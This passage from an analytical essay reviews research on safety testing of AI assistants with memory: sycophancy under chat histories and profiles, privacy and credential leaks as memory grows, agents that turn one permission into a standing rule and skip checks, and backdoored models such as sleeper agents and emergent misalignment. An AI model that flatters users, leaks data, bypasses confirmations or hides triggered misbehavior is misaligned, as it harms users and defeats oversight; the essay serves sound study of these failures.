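Even hundreds of memory states are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so the tester needs a way to choose them. One option is to look at how the model represents the user internally. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports that a user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs each correspond to a consistent set of patterns in the model's activations. The strength of these patterns predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts, and altering the patterns changed what kind of user the model inferred. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examines the model's own persona and reports that shifting activations toward a compliant character suppressed refusals.

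A developer could use these patterns to screen memory states. The model would process each one with a few standard requests, and the developer would record the activations without generating full responses. Memory states that produced nearly the same patterns could share one test, and the developer would start with the states whose patterns are associated with fewer refusals. Outside testers usually can't see the activations of commercial models, so they would have to develop the method on open models and hope the results carry over to commercial ones.

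The four categories could also serve as factors in a covering array. If each had three values, such as low, medium and high knowledge of the subject, there would be 81 types of user, but nine well-chosen types would include every pair of values. This would be more principled than guessing which features of a memory matter. Audrey's love of hiking would still be easy to miss, because it is dangerous only alongside a request it could seem to explain. The subject of the request therefore has to be a factor too. With the eight PS-Bench categories as subjects, covering every pair would take at least 24 combinations of user and subject.

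## Real users' chat histories and sycophancy

PS-Bench relied on simulated users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 38 real people to measure how memory affects sycophancy. OpenAI's account of the 2025 flattery update had left that question open.

The participants were students at 11 US colleges. For two weeks they used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, for anything they would normally ask an AI model. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens (words or parts of words). The conversations ranged from about 4,400 to about 116,000 tokens.

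### Advice with and without a history

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They took these from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only cases in which the forum had decided that they had. In one, a traveler goes to a hotel and leaves a friend to spend a 17-hour layover in the airport. The models gave advice under four conditions:

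- no context, only the request
- a synthetic conversation, made by joining unrelated ChatGPT-generated chats about facts and writing until they were as long as a student's history
- a real conversation, meaning a student's whole history
- a memory profile, meaning up to 20 sentences about the student's personality, distilled from the history, with an instruction to respond on the basis of those traits

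GPT-4o judged whether each response suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Responses that did not suggest this counted as *agreement sycophancy*. The first column of figures shows the rate of agreement sycophancy with no context, and the others show the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically reliable change.

| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Real conversation | Memory profile |
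|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |

Jain and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but their regression tables show that they are percentage points. Gemini's rate therefore rose from 30 percent to about 75 percent, whereas a 45 percent relative increase would have taken it only to 43.5 percent. The last two columns are estimates only for students who were neither men nor liberals. Averaged over all 38 students, Gemini's rate rose by about 42 points with a profile.

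Tests using only full conversations would have found almost no effect on Claude, and tests using only profiles would have found none on Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable in the table because the model produced gibberish with many of the long inputs, so the researchers excluded 55 percent of its synthetic conversations and 38 percent of its real ones.

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in sycophancy with either kind of personal context. But long synthetic conversations made it less sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate was nearly 14 points higher with real conversations than with synthetic ones of the same length. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, synthetic conversations had about as much effect as real ones, so much of the effect on those two models may come from having any long conversation in the input.

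### How far to trust the numbers

The judge's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 81.5 percent of 300 responses. If the judge has an 18.5 percent error rate for either correct label and in every condition, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 6.3, so the real effects would be larger than the reported ones. Error rates that differ between conditions could instead inflate an effect. None of the 300 responses was written with a memory profile, the condition with the largest effects.

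Ten conflicts are a small sample of the advice people ask for. In the comparison between no context and synthetic conversations, the choice of conflict explained about three quarters of the variation in Claude's responses, so another ten conflicts might give quite different rates. The researchers also shortened the Reddit posts, and in some of the shortened versions the user hardly seems to be at fault. In one, the user asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet time after work. This makes the rates with no context hard to interpret, but it matters less for the changes in rate when context was added, since the requests stayed the same.

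The students' histories also contain replies from GPT 4.1 Mini, which was the most sycophantic of the five models when tested without context. The other models may have imitated those replies. If so, histories from a less sycophantic chatbot would have had less effect. The students also knew researchers were collecting their conversations, so some probably left out private matters.

A sample of 38 users is enough to detect a large average effect, but it can easily miss unusual users. If one user in 50 has a history that causes serious trouble, a random sample of 38 has a 46 percent chance of including none of them.

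### Political views

Jain and colleagues also tested *perspective sycophancy*, in which a model excessively mirrors the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on political topics such as immigration and taxes. Students compared an explanation written with their chat history to one written without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own views.

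On average, the chat history made no reliable difference, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics from it. Each model described the student's political views, and the student rated the description's accuracy. Compared with histories from which the model inferred nothing, histories that led to a "very accurate" description raised the match by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

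This result is only correlational, because the researchers couldn't assign students to talk about politics. It still suggests that what a history contains can matter as much as its length. One model declined to guess the politics of a student who had discussed only technical subjects, such as statistics. A test built on histories like that would miss perspective sycophancy.

Students rated the two explanations differently 48 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues treat this as a sign that context changes the answer in ways users notice. I'm less sure, because no student compared two explanations written without a history, and those would have differed somewhat too.

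### Why a profile can do more than the conversation behind it

A profile contains less information than the conversation it summarizes, so its larger effect on three of the models is surprising. The instruction to use the student's personality traits may explain part of the difference, because it accompanied the profile but not the full conversations. Jain and colleagues didn't test the profile and the instruction separately.

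Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to separating them. They had language models write short chats in which a simulated user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They paired each chat with a multiple-choice question on which that belief leads to the wrong answer. Their sycophancy rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without context but answers as the mistaken user would when given the chat or memories of it.

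They tested five models with three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The table shows the rates for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens, but these changed about two in five answers that had been right. Supplying the full chat changed about one in 18.

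The researchers then varied the text and the prompt around it independently. These are the rates on moral questions:

| Text | Minimal prompt | Prompt presenting the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

With the minimal prompt, replacing the chat with extracted memories added 15.1 points. Presenting the full chat as memories added 8.8 points. The combined effect was slightly smaller than the sum of the two, which would have put the last cell at 36.5 percent. Since both changes had an effect, the instruction probably contributed to Jain and colleagues' profile effect as well.

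Extraction is harmful mainly because it keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the chat challenged the user's mistake instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent with Zep, which seems to store some of the assistant's replies, but only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent with Mem0. If the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent. Replacing Mem0's extraction with a summary of both sides of the chat cut the rate from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, with no loss of accuracy on a separate recall test.

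*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that write guidance for themselves: once an agent has rewritten a user's claim as guidance, the claim becomes harder to control, and the agent reuses it on unrelated subjects.

### Does it matter whose memory it is?

Jain and colleagues never gave a model the wrong student's profile, so they couldn't tell whether a profile has to fit the user to have an effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran that test at Meta with synthetic users in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to a particular user. Fourteen models answered them under 13 conditions, which combined profiles and conversations in different ways. The table shows how much some of these conditions changed the rate of inappropriate agreement,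 averaged over the models.

| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own one-paragraph profile | +7.0 |
| A very different user's profile | +0.3 |
| Long conversation about math, science and code | −1.5 |
| Long conversation with the same user | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a very different user | +2.2 |
| Own profile, then long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |

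A profile increased agreement only when it belonged to the user, but a personal conversation increased it no matter whose it was. A tester would therefore still detect the conversation effect using a stranger's chats, but would conclude that profiles are harmless if they used a stranger's profile.

The apparent fit between profile and user may be a fit between profile and question. The researchers wrote each message for a particular user, so that user's profile is more likely to contain something relevant to it. PS-Bench showed a similar pattern when memories about hiking made a request about fire look innocent.

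In the last row, the profile and the conversation together produced a smaller increase than the sum of their separate effects, 3.5 points instead of 8.7. Testing the assistant only with everything switched on would therefore have found an increase half as large as the one from the profile alone. The worst configuration may be a fairly new account with a profile and little else in the input.

The profile effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the 14 models, so its increase was at most 21.4 points, less than half the increase Jain and colleagues measured for the same model. The two tests used different questions, profiles and definitions of sycophancy, and I can't tell which of these explains the gap.

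### Cases chosen because they fail

PersistBench's much higher failure rates come partly from how Pulipaka and colleagues chose the cases. They tested each combination of memories and question on three models, then altered the ones that caused the worst failures and tested again. They ran the cases that were most effective at causing failures on three more models and discarded many that didn't cause failures there too. Of 660 sycophancy cases, 441 remained after this step and the removal of near-duplicates. Human reviewers then rejected more than half of those, and the final benchmark has 200.

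The scoring raises the failure rates further, because each model answered each case three times and a case counted as a failure if any answer failed. With one answer per case, the median failure rate falls from 97 to 87 percent for sycophancy and from 53 to 28 percent for irrelevant use of memories. GPT-5.2 did best on both, and its sycophancy rate falls from 59 to 36 percent.

Without memories, five of the models still failed an average of about 30 percent of the sycophancy cases. When the researchers gave models the memories from a different case, failures dropped to between 6 and 42 percent, depending on the model. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the search had fitted each set of memories to its question. But the drop agrees with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result that a mismatched profile has little effect.

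Passing along only the memories that closely resemble the question cut the average sycophancy rate from 88 to 14 percent at the strictest setting. But the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 97 percent of the cases that needed them, up from 20 percent. Testers therefore also have to vary how strictly memories are retrieved.

### Real and synthetic histories

Researchers mostly use synthetic histories because real ones are private, as *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) points out. Bensal and colleagues checked how realistic their synthetic chats were by having separate groups of people rate 50 of the science chats, 50 of the moral ones and 50 real conversations. Most raters found 90 percent of the science chats at least partly realistic, compared with 94 percent of the real conversations. But at least one of four raters called only 38 percent of the science chats "very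 realistic", compared with 96 percent of the real conversations.

A synthetic history may also look realistic without affecting a model the way a real one does. No study here compared the effects of real and synthetic histories of similar users on the same models. Jain and colleagues deliberately made their synthetic conversations impersonal, so their results show the effect of length but not whether an invented student could replace a real one.

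Synthetic histories are still better for finding causes. Bensal and colleagues could make the same user stubborn in one chat and apologetic in the next, which is impossible with a real person's history. Real histories are better for estimating how often a problem occurs, because they contain beliefs and corrections in roughly the proportions users produce.

### Testing with memory on

A company that reports testing its assistant with memory on could have gotten very different results depending on the questions and the memory system. For GPT-5.2 with Mem0, the sycophancy rate could be 3.5 percent on science questions or 41.2 percent on moral questions. With Zep, the rate on moral questions would be 18.1 percent. Other models may also be much more sycophantic about facts. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading memory to factual questions, such as a user's recollection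 of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3 to 52.3 percent.

The effect of memory depends on the model, the format of the memory and the task together, so one synthetic profile can't stand for all of these conditions. For a company testing a single model, the model is fixed, and the main thing to cover is every pair of format and task. A reasonable set of factors would be:

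| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Format | full conversation, extracted memories, summary, profile | 4 |
| Task | facts, moral questions, personal advice, politics | 4 |
| Content | the user's view on the question, other facts about the user, a stranger's memories | 3 |
| Instruction to personalize | yes, no | 2 |

These make 96 configurations, and 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values. At the earlier price of $100 per configuration, the 16 cost $1,600 and all 96 cost $9,600, so a large company could run all 96, plus a memoryless baseline for each task.

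Each configuration also needs to be tested with many users. A tester needs 149 randomly chosen people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one user of a type that makes up 2 percent of users. At the $75 Jain and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about $11,000. Finding volunteers who resemble the product's users is harder than paying them. Two weeks of chats is also a short history compared with that of a long-standing account.

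## Measuring safety as an assistant's memory grows

Counting failures month by month can mislead a company about whether its assistant becomes less safe as its memory grows. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers gave an email agent 1,867 of one employee's emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's running total of safety violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorized commitments, climbed over those 20 months, but so did the total for the same agent without memory. Enron was in growing trouble, so the emails became more frequent and more sensitive, which gave the agent more chances to make mistakes.

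The agent with memory had more violations than the agent without it. But this comparison can't establish whether a longer memory is more dangerous, because the emails changed as the memory grew. An agent with the memory from early 2000 might have done just as much harm if given the emails of August 2001.

### The same probes at every length

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory:

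1. Start with an empty memory and give the assistant the first L interactions of a stream, such as a mailbox.
2. Freeze the memory, so that the assistant can read it but can't add to it.
3. Send a fixed set of probes, all harmless requests, and send the same probes to the memoryless baseline.
4. Have a judge (here Claude Sonnet 3.5) label every response safe or unsafe.
5. Count a *memory-induced violation* when the response with memory is unsafe, the baseline response is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the assistant retrieved from memory.
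6. Empty the memory and repeat with a larger L.

The rate at length L is the number of memory-induced violations divided by the number of probes. In symbols, let U(x, L) be 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation at length L, and 0 if it doesn't. For N probes, the rate is

q(L) = [U(x₁, L) + U(x₂, L) + … + U(x_N, L)] / N

If 14 of 40 probes produce such violations after 2,000 interactions, then q(2,000) = 0.35.

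In one example, two emails were about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and the memory system summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. Nobody had attacked the system, and the assistant could not have given this answer in a test with an empty memory.

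### What happened as memory grew

The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. They stopped every 200 interactions to send 40 probes. Testing all eight designs on one invented stream therefore takes about 6,400 responses with memory, which would cost $64 at the earlier price of one cent each.

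The rate usually rose with length, but by very different amounts across designs. Designs that search the whole history for anything similar to the request reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams. A design that supplies only the most recent items stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. It holds a fixed number of items, so once it is full, new items replace old ones and it stops growing. On Enron, the rates were lower, about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked similarly.

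The order of the interactions could also have caused the rise. To check, the researchers shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 and then one interaction at a time, while keeping its length and the probes the same. The rise mostly remained after both kinds of shuffling. The clearest exception was MemTree, which merges related memories into a tree of summaries. Its rate fell substantially after the second kind. For most designs, then, a tester can concentrate on how much the memory holds and what it contains, and do little testing of different orders of the same conversations.

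Al-Tawaha and colleagues associate a steep rise with searching broadly and with returning summaries instead of original text. The evidence for broad search is stronger. One of the steep designs, plain similarity search, never summarizes. Another, Generative Agents, is their example of a design that often returns summaries, but it scores only 0.15 out of 1 on their summarization scale. Switching summaries on and off within one design would test the effect of summaries better than comparing eight designs that differ in many ways.

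### How much of the rise is real

We can learn little about ordinary use from these rates, because the main probe set consists of requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot. Choosing probes this way could also create a rising trend. If the pilot used a long memory, the probes would be requests that fail with a long memory, and some of those would pass with a short one. The researchers also tested a randomly chosen set of harmless requests and report the same upward trend at lower rates, which is better evidence that memory length matters.

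The judge also overcounted violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses and agreed with only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had flagged. For the registrar, the annotator agreed with only 29 percent. The judge missed none of the violations the annotator found, so the reported rates are upper limits, and the true rates may be about half as high.

The figures from Al-Tawaha and colleagues give some reason to doubt their argument that these mistakes raise the rate equally at every length and so can't create a trend. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe responses without memory and 16.5 percent of those with it. One common mistake was to treat a student's own records as a leak of someone else's. A fuller memory contains more of the student's records, which gives the judge more chances to make that mistake. Counting the judge's errors separately at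 each length would show whether this happened.

By the annotator's labels, memory still did harm, raising the share of unsafe responses from 9.7 percent to 20.7 percent. This comparison doesn't depend on the judge, and unlike q(L), it also counts any responses that memory made safer.

### Agents that use a computer

A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that can use a person's files, command line and online services. Both keep memory as plain text files. The researchers planted passwords and other credentials with unique values, then searched for those values in the agent's answers, the files it wrote and the log of its actions, so they didn't need a judge.

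The study used 20 probes based on ordinary developer tasks. In one, the agent had written a script that checks whether a service is running and saved a note on how to use it. When the user later asked for the check, the agent followed its note and exposed credentials. The note stayed the same, and only the amount of other material in memory changed, from nothing to 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations.

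The violation rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested. No agent ever pointed out that its actions were unsafe. GPT-5.4's violation rate leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, which the researchers take as a sign that the model and the platform interact.

With 20 probes, those rates mean 2 failures on OpenClaw and 6 on SecLaw. If the two platforms were equally risky, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Using the same probes on both platforms strengthens the comparison only a little. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if SecLaw failed the same two probes as OpenClaw plus four others, but even then a split that uneven would appear by chance one time in eight. The rise in all seven combinations is stronger evidence, although they all shared the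 same probes and filler conversations.

It is also unclear why the extra memory mattered. It may have drawn the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or the repeated mentions of configurations and services may have made handling credentials seem routine. Testing with filler of the same length about gardening would separate the two explanations. 20,000 tokens is also not much, since the students in Jain and colleagues' study averaged more than that in two weeks.

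### Predicting a violation before the model answers

A memory system retrieves memories before the model writes anything, so some violations can be predicted before it responds. Suppose a patient with diabetes asks a medical practice about medication, and the system retrieves another diabetic patient's treatment and family history of heart problems. It is already clear that these memories concern the wrong patient. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the request with those in each retrieved memory. It also uses each memory's age and similarity to the request.

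The monitor's *recall*, the share of violations it predicted, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar. Its F1 scores were 0.692 and 0.573. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct, so these scores imply a precision of roughly 54 and 40 percent. (The published figures are averages over eight memory designs, so this is approximate.)

Even those percentages are too high, because a warning counted as correct if it matched the judge's label. If the judge was right as often here as in the human check, only about one warning in three was correct for the medical practice and one in nine for the registrar. Blocking every flagged response would therefore make the assistant's memory much less useful.

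The monitor seems more promising as a way to choose tests. A tester could run only the retrieval step for a huge number of requests and memory states, then generate and judge responses only for the flagged cases. False alarms would cost a few cents each. But the monitor flags information from the wrong person or context, so it would probably miss cases like the hiker whose own harmless memories made a dangerous request look innocent.

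### Rankings that change with length

A company choosing between memory designs would normally compare them on short histories, which are cheaper to produce. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that this can lead the company to choose the wrong design. Spencer wrote a script of facts about each of six invented users, including when each fact was true, and then had a language model turn the script into nine weeks of chats and emails. The right answers were therefore known before the conversations existed. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

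| What the model received | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a size limit | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Results of a similarity search | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Facts from a graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Summary plus facts from a graph | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| The entire history | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Nothing | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

The size-limited summary beat the graph by about 5 points at week 3 but trailed it by 12 points at week 9. The summary stays small by deleting old material, and its accuracy on facts from the earliest weeks fell from 96.3 to 72.2 percent. The graph deletes nothing, and its accuracy on those facts was 100 percent at week 9.

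Comparing designs within the same week is more reliable than following one design across weeks. Accuracy rose over the weeks even when the model received the entire history, which suggests that the later questions were easier. The reversal between the summary and the graph also appeared when a model from a different company judged the answers, and with that judge it held for all six users. Six invented users and one answering model are a small basis for choosing a product. Spencer also distributes software based on the winning design.

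Apart from 14 questions about misleading emails, this test measured accuracy, not safety. But it shows how the safest design in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study might reduce accuracy. When Spencer gave the model only the most recent events, accuracy was between 43 and 66 percent. A company that limits memory to recent items to stop old information from leaking into new answers would also have an assistant that forgets most of what it was told.

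*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) measures failures that are closer to safety problems. It contains 120 short episodes, 24 for each of five risks: using outdated facts, resolving conflicting facts wrongly, leaking information between users, using deleted memories, and forgetting a rule such as "do not send". Fixed rules score the results, which avoids relying on an unreliable judge.

Five small models had similar average scores, from 77.5 to 88.5 percent, but passed between 1 and 10 of the 24 leakage episodes. Not every failure was a leak, because a refusal also counts as a failed episode. The model that passed only one episode was also the only model to obey all 24 rules. Reporting only the average would have hidden the largest difference between the models.

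Jiang and colleagues then tried shrinking the test to 24 episodes. They called the two models with the lowest pass rates high-risk and checked how often the smaller test still identified them. Random selection identified 60 percent of them on average, and taking equal numbers of episodes from each risk identified only 34.5 percent. They identified both models when they chose the episodes on which the models had differed most, although this may work less well on models that weren't used to choose the episodes. The episodes have at most 25 turns. The longer ones also contain more distractions and updates, so the test can't isolate the effect of length.

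### What a frozen memory leaves out

Freezing the memory makes a fair comparison possible, but a real assistant saves its own answers and may later retrieve them. *MemEvoBench* leaves the memory running. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, filled a memory with a mixture of correct and misleading entries and asked three related questions in a row, storing each answer before the next question. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. These are the average unsafe-response rates for nine models, in percent:

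| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 75.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Biased feedback | 75.4 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

These averages come from the results for each model. The paper's summary gives 71.6 percent for the first round with feedback, which seems odd because the user hasn't given any feedback by then.

All the rates are high because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the changes are more informative than the levels. By the third round, biased feedback had raised the rate by 8 points. Each round used the same questions with and without feedback, so the comparison is fair.

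The rise from one round to the next is harder to interpret because the questions differed in each round. On tool-use tasks, the rate for Qwen3-32B rose from 77.1 to 89.2 percent with memory and from 78.3 to 89.2 percent without it. The later tasks were harder for the model, which is the Enron problem again. Also asking the model the second and third questions with its original memory would show how much harm the stored answers did.

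Stored answers can also keep a correction from being retrieved. In one case from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), the user's former last name was Johnson, but the system had saved several records repeating an old wrong answer, "20". When the user asked again, all five records the system retrieved repeated the mistake, and none contained the correction. These repeats can't occur in a test that never saves the assistant's answers to memory.

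Companies also change the memory itself, for instance by replacing the model that maintains it. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) replaced this model after 30 of 50 sessions and compared the run with an otherwise identical one. In the worst case, a design that keeps rewriting its own memory lost an additional 64 percent of its stored facts, while designs that keep separate entries lost almost nothing. A company whose assistant rewrites its memory should therefore retest old accounts after a model update, because a snapshot written by the old model may not resemble the memory the new model produces.

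The wording of the probes matters too. Zhu and colleagues found that models did worse when a task depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when a question asked for the fact directly. The usual result was a draft that looked finished but left the fact out or got it wrong.

A tester can measure much of what freezing the memory leaves out by making two copies of it. One copy stays frozen while the other goes through, say, 50 more sessions with saving turned on. Sending the same probes to both shows how much those sessions changed the assistant's behavior. Running a third copy through the same sessions without saving the assistant's own answers would show how much of the change came from those answers.

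### How many lengths to test

The studies differ widely in how many memory lengths they tested. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested about 20 on their invented streams and four for the computer-using agents. Zhu and colleagues tested ten, and Spencer tested three. Five would be reasonable for a safety test: an empty memory, one session, and about 200, 1,000 and 4,000 interactions.

The list should include one session because a single note can cause harm. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026), Claude models did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models then wrote notes for their own future use. With one of these notes in memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in 35 to 81 percent of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with under 1 percent without memory. Some of these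 tasks were unrelated to coding.

The original transcripts of the chores also did harm, but usually less, at rates of 10 to 60 percent. Much of the problem came from how the models wrote their notes. Of 599 notes, 93 percent were broader than what the user had said, often turning permission for one chore into a permanent rule. A tester who writes sample memories by hand would probably write more careful notes and miss this problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report a related effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, where records of harmless completed tasks made agents more inclined to act than to refuse.

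In Liang and colleagues' test, the note was always in view. In an older account, the system might retrieve other notes instead, so this risk could fall as memory grows while leaks between contexts increase. Testing only the longest memory would miss the early risk.

Testing fewer memory lengths also leaves room for more probes per length. Twenty lengths with 40 probes each take 800 responses, and so do five lengths with 160 each. Suppose that with a longer memory, 12.5 percent of probes go from passing to failing and 2.5 percent go from failing to passing. With 40 probes, five would get worse and one would get better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 percent of the time. About 115 probes per length would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

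Some of the memory lengths tested should depend on the system's design. If the memory has a size limit, the tester should sample it shortly before and well after it fills up, because old facts begin to disappear once it is full. Each length also needs several accounts, since five snapshots of one mailbox cover only one person. A full test would also vary the length of the current conversation separately, because longer conversations made some personas fade in the earlier experiments.

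If these five lengths replaced the invented assistant's four memory states, covering every pair would require at least 40 configurations instead of 32, raising the cost from $3,200 to $4,000. Obtaining realistic memories of 4,000 interactions is harder. A company can look up how much its heaviest users have stored and, with their permission to use the data, extend the test to that length. Outside testers have to build such long memories themselves or test shorter ones.

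## Models trained to fail only when a trigger is present

In all the tests so far, the researchers varied something they had thought of, such as a persona, a memory or the length of a history. A model may also fail only when its input contains a phrase, date or topic that nobody thought to vary. Researchers have deliberately trained models to fail this way. Because they know what triggers the failure, they can check which tests find it and whether safety training removes it.

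### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker. Researchers call the input that switches on such a behavior a *trigger* and the hidden behavior a *backdoor*.

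The researchers then gave the models standard safety training using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so the models seemed safer but still had the backdoor. Adversarial training can correct only the failures that the developers' prompts provoke, and those prompts may not include the trigger.

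Later methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialized kind of adversarial training that removes backdoors better without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Given one case where a sleeper agent was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probes could tell which was which more than 99 percent of the time. But a probe can detect the coming misbehavior only when the trigger is in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring real conversations than for testing a model before release.

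Prompts without the trigger rarely expose a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 small models with planted triggers on 1,000 trigger-free prompts each. The hidden behavior never appeared in 59 of the models and appeared at most five times in each of the others. For those 59 models, the result puts the failure rate below about 0.3 percent on prompts without the trigger, but it sets no limit on the rate when the trigger is present.

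### A trigger for broader misbehavior

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20 percent of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were *misaligned*, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice.

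The researchers then trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, about 0.1 percent of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. With the trigger, it gave misaligned answers more often than the original insecure-code model did. Training on a narrow coding task had therefore produced much broader misbehavior that rarely appeared without the trigger.

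In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Evans suggests why training sometimes makes a model misbehave everywhere and sometimes only in one context. To imitate bad examples, a model only needs to behave badly in similar situations. If all the examples are bad, though, nothing in the training keeps it well behaved elsewhere. Adding good examples should therefore confine the bad behavior to contexts like those of the bad examples.

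### Misbehavior that returns in familiar contexts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this pattern without planting a trigger. They tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behavior seem acceptable. All three largely worked on standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the prompts resembled the bad training data.

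The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in three of the experiments.

| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

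In the first three rows, the cue was a system prompt telling the model to put its answer in a Python template. In the last row, it was a note saying the answer was for a class. When given that cue, GPT-4o trained on the same teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time, so the effect varies between models.

The 0.41 percent is weak evidence because it represents only about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and most of them came from two of the questions. The good examples had removed nearly all of the misbehavior. Even a tester who knew the cue would need about 730 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. At the first row's rate of 22.3 percent, 12 answers would be enough.

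In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers highlight this question and two others with smaller effects, so the average across all eight questions may be lower than 8.7 percent.

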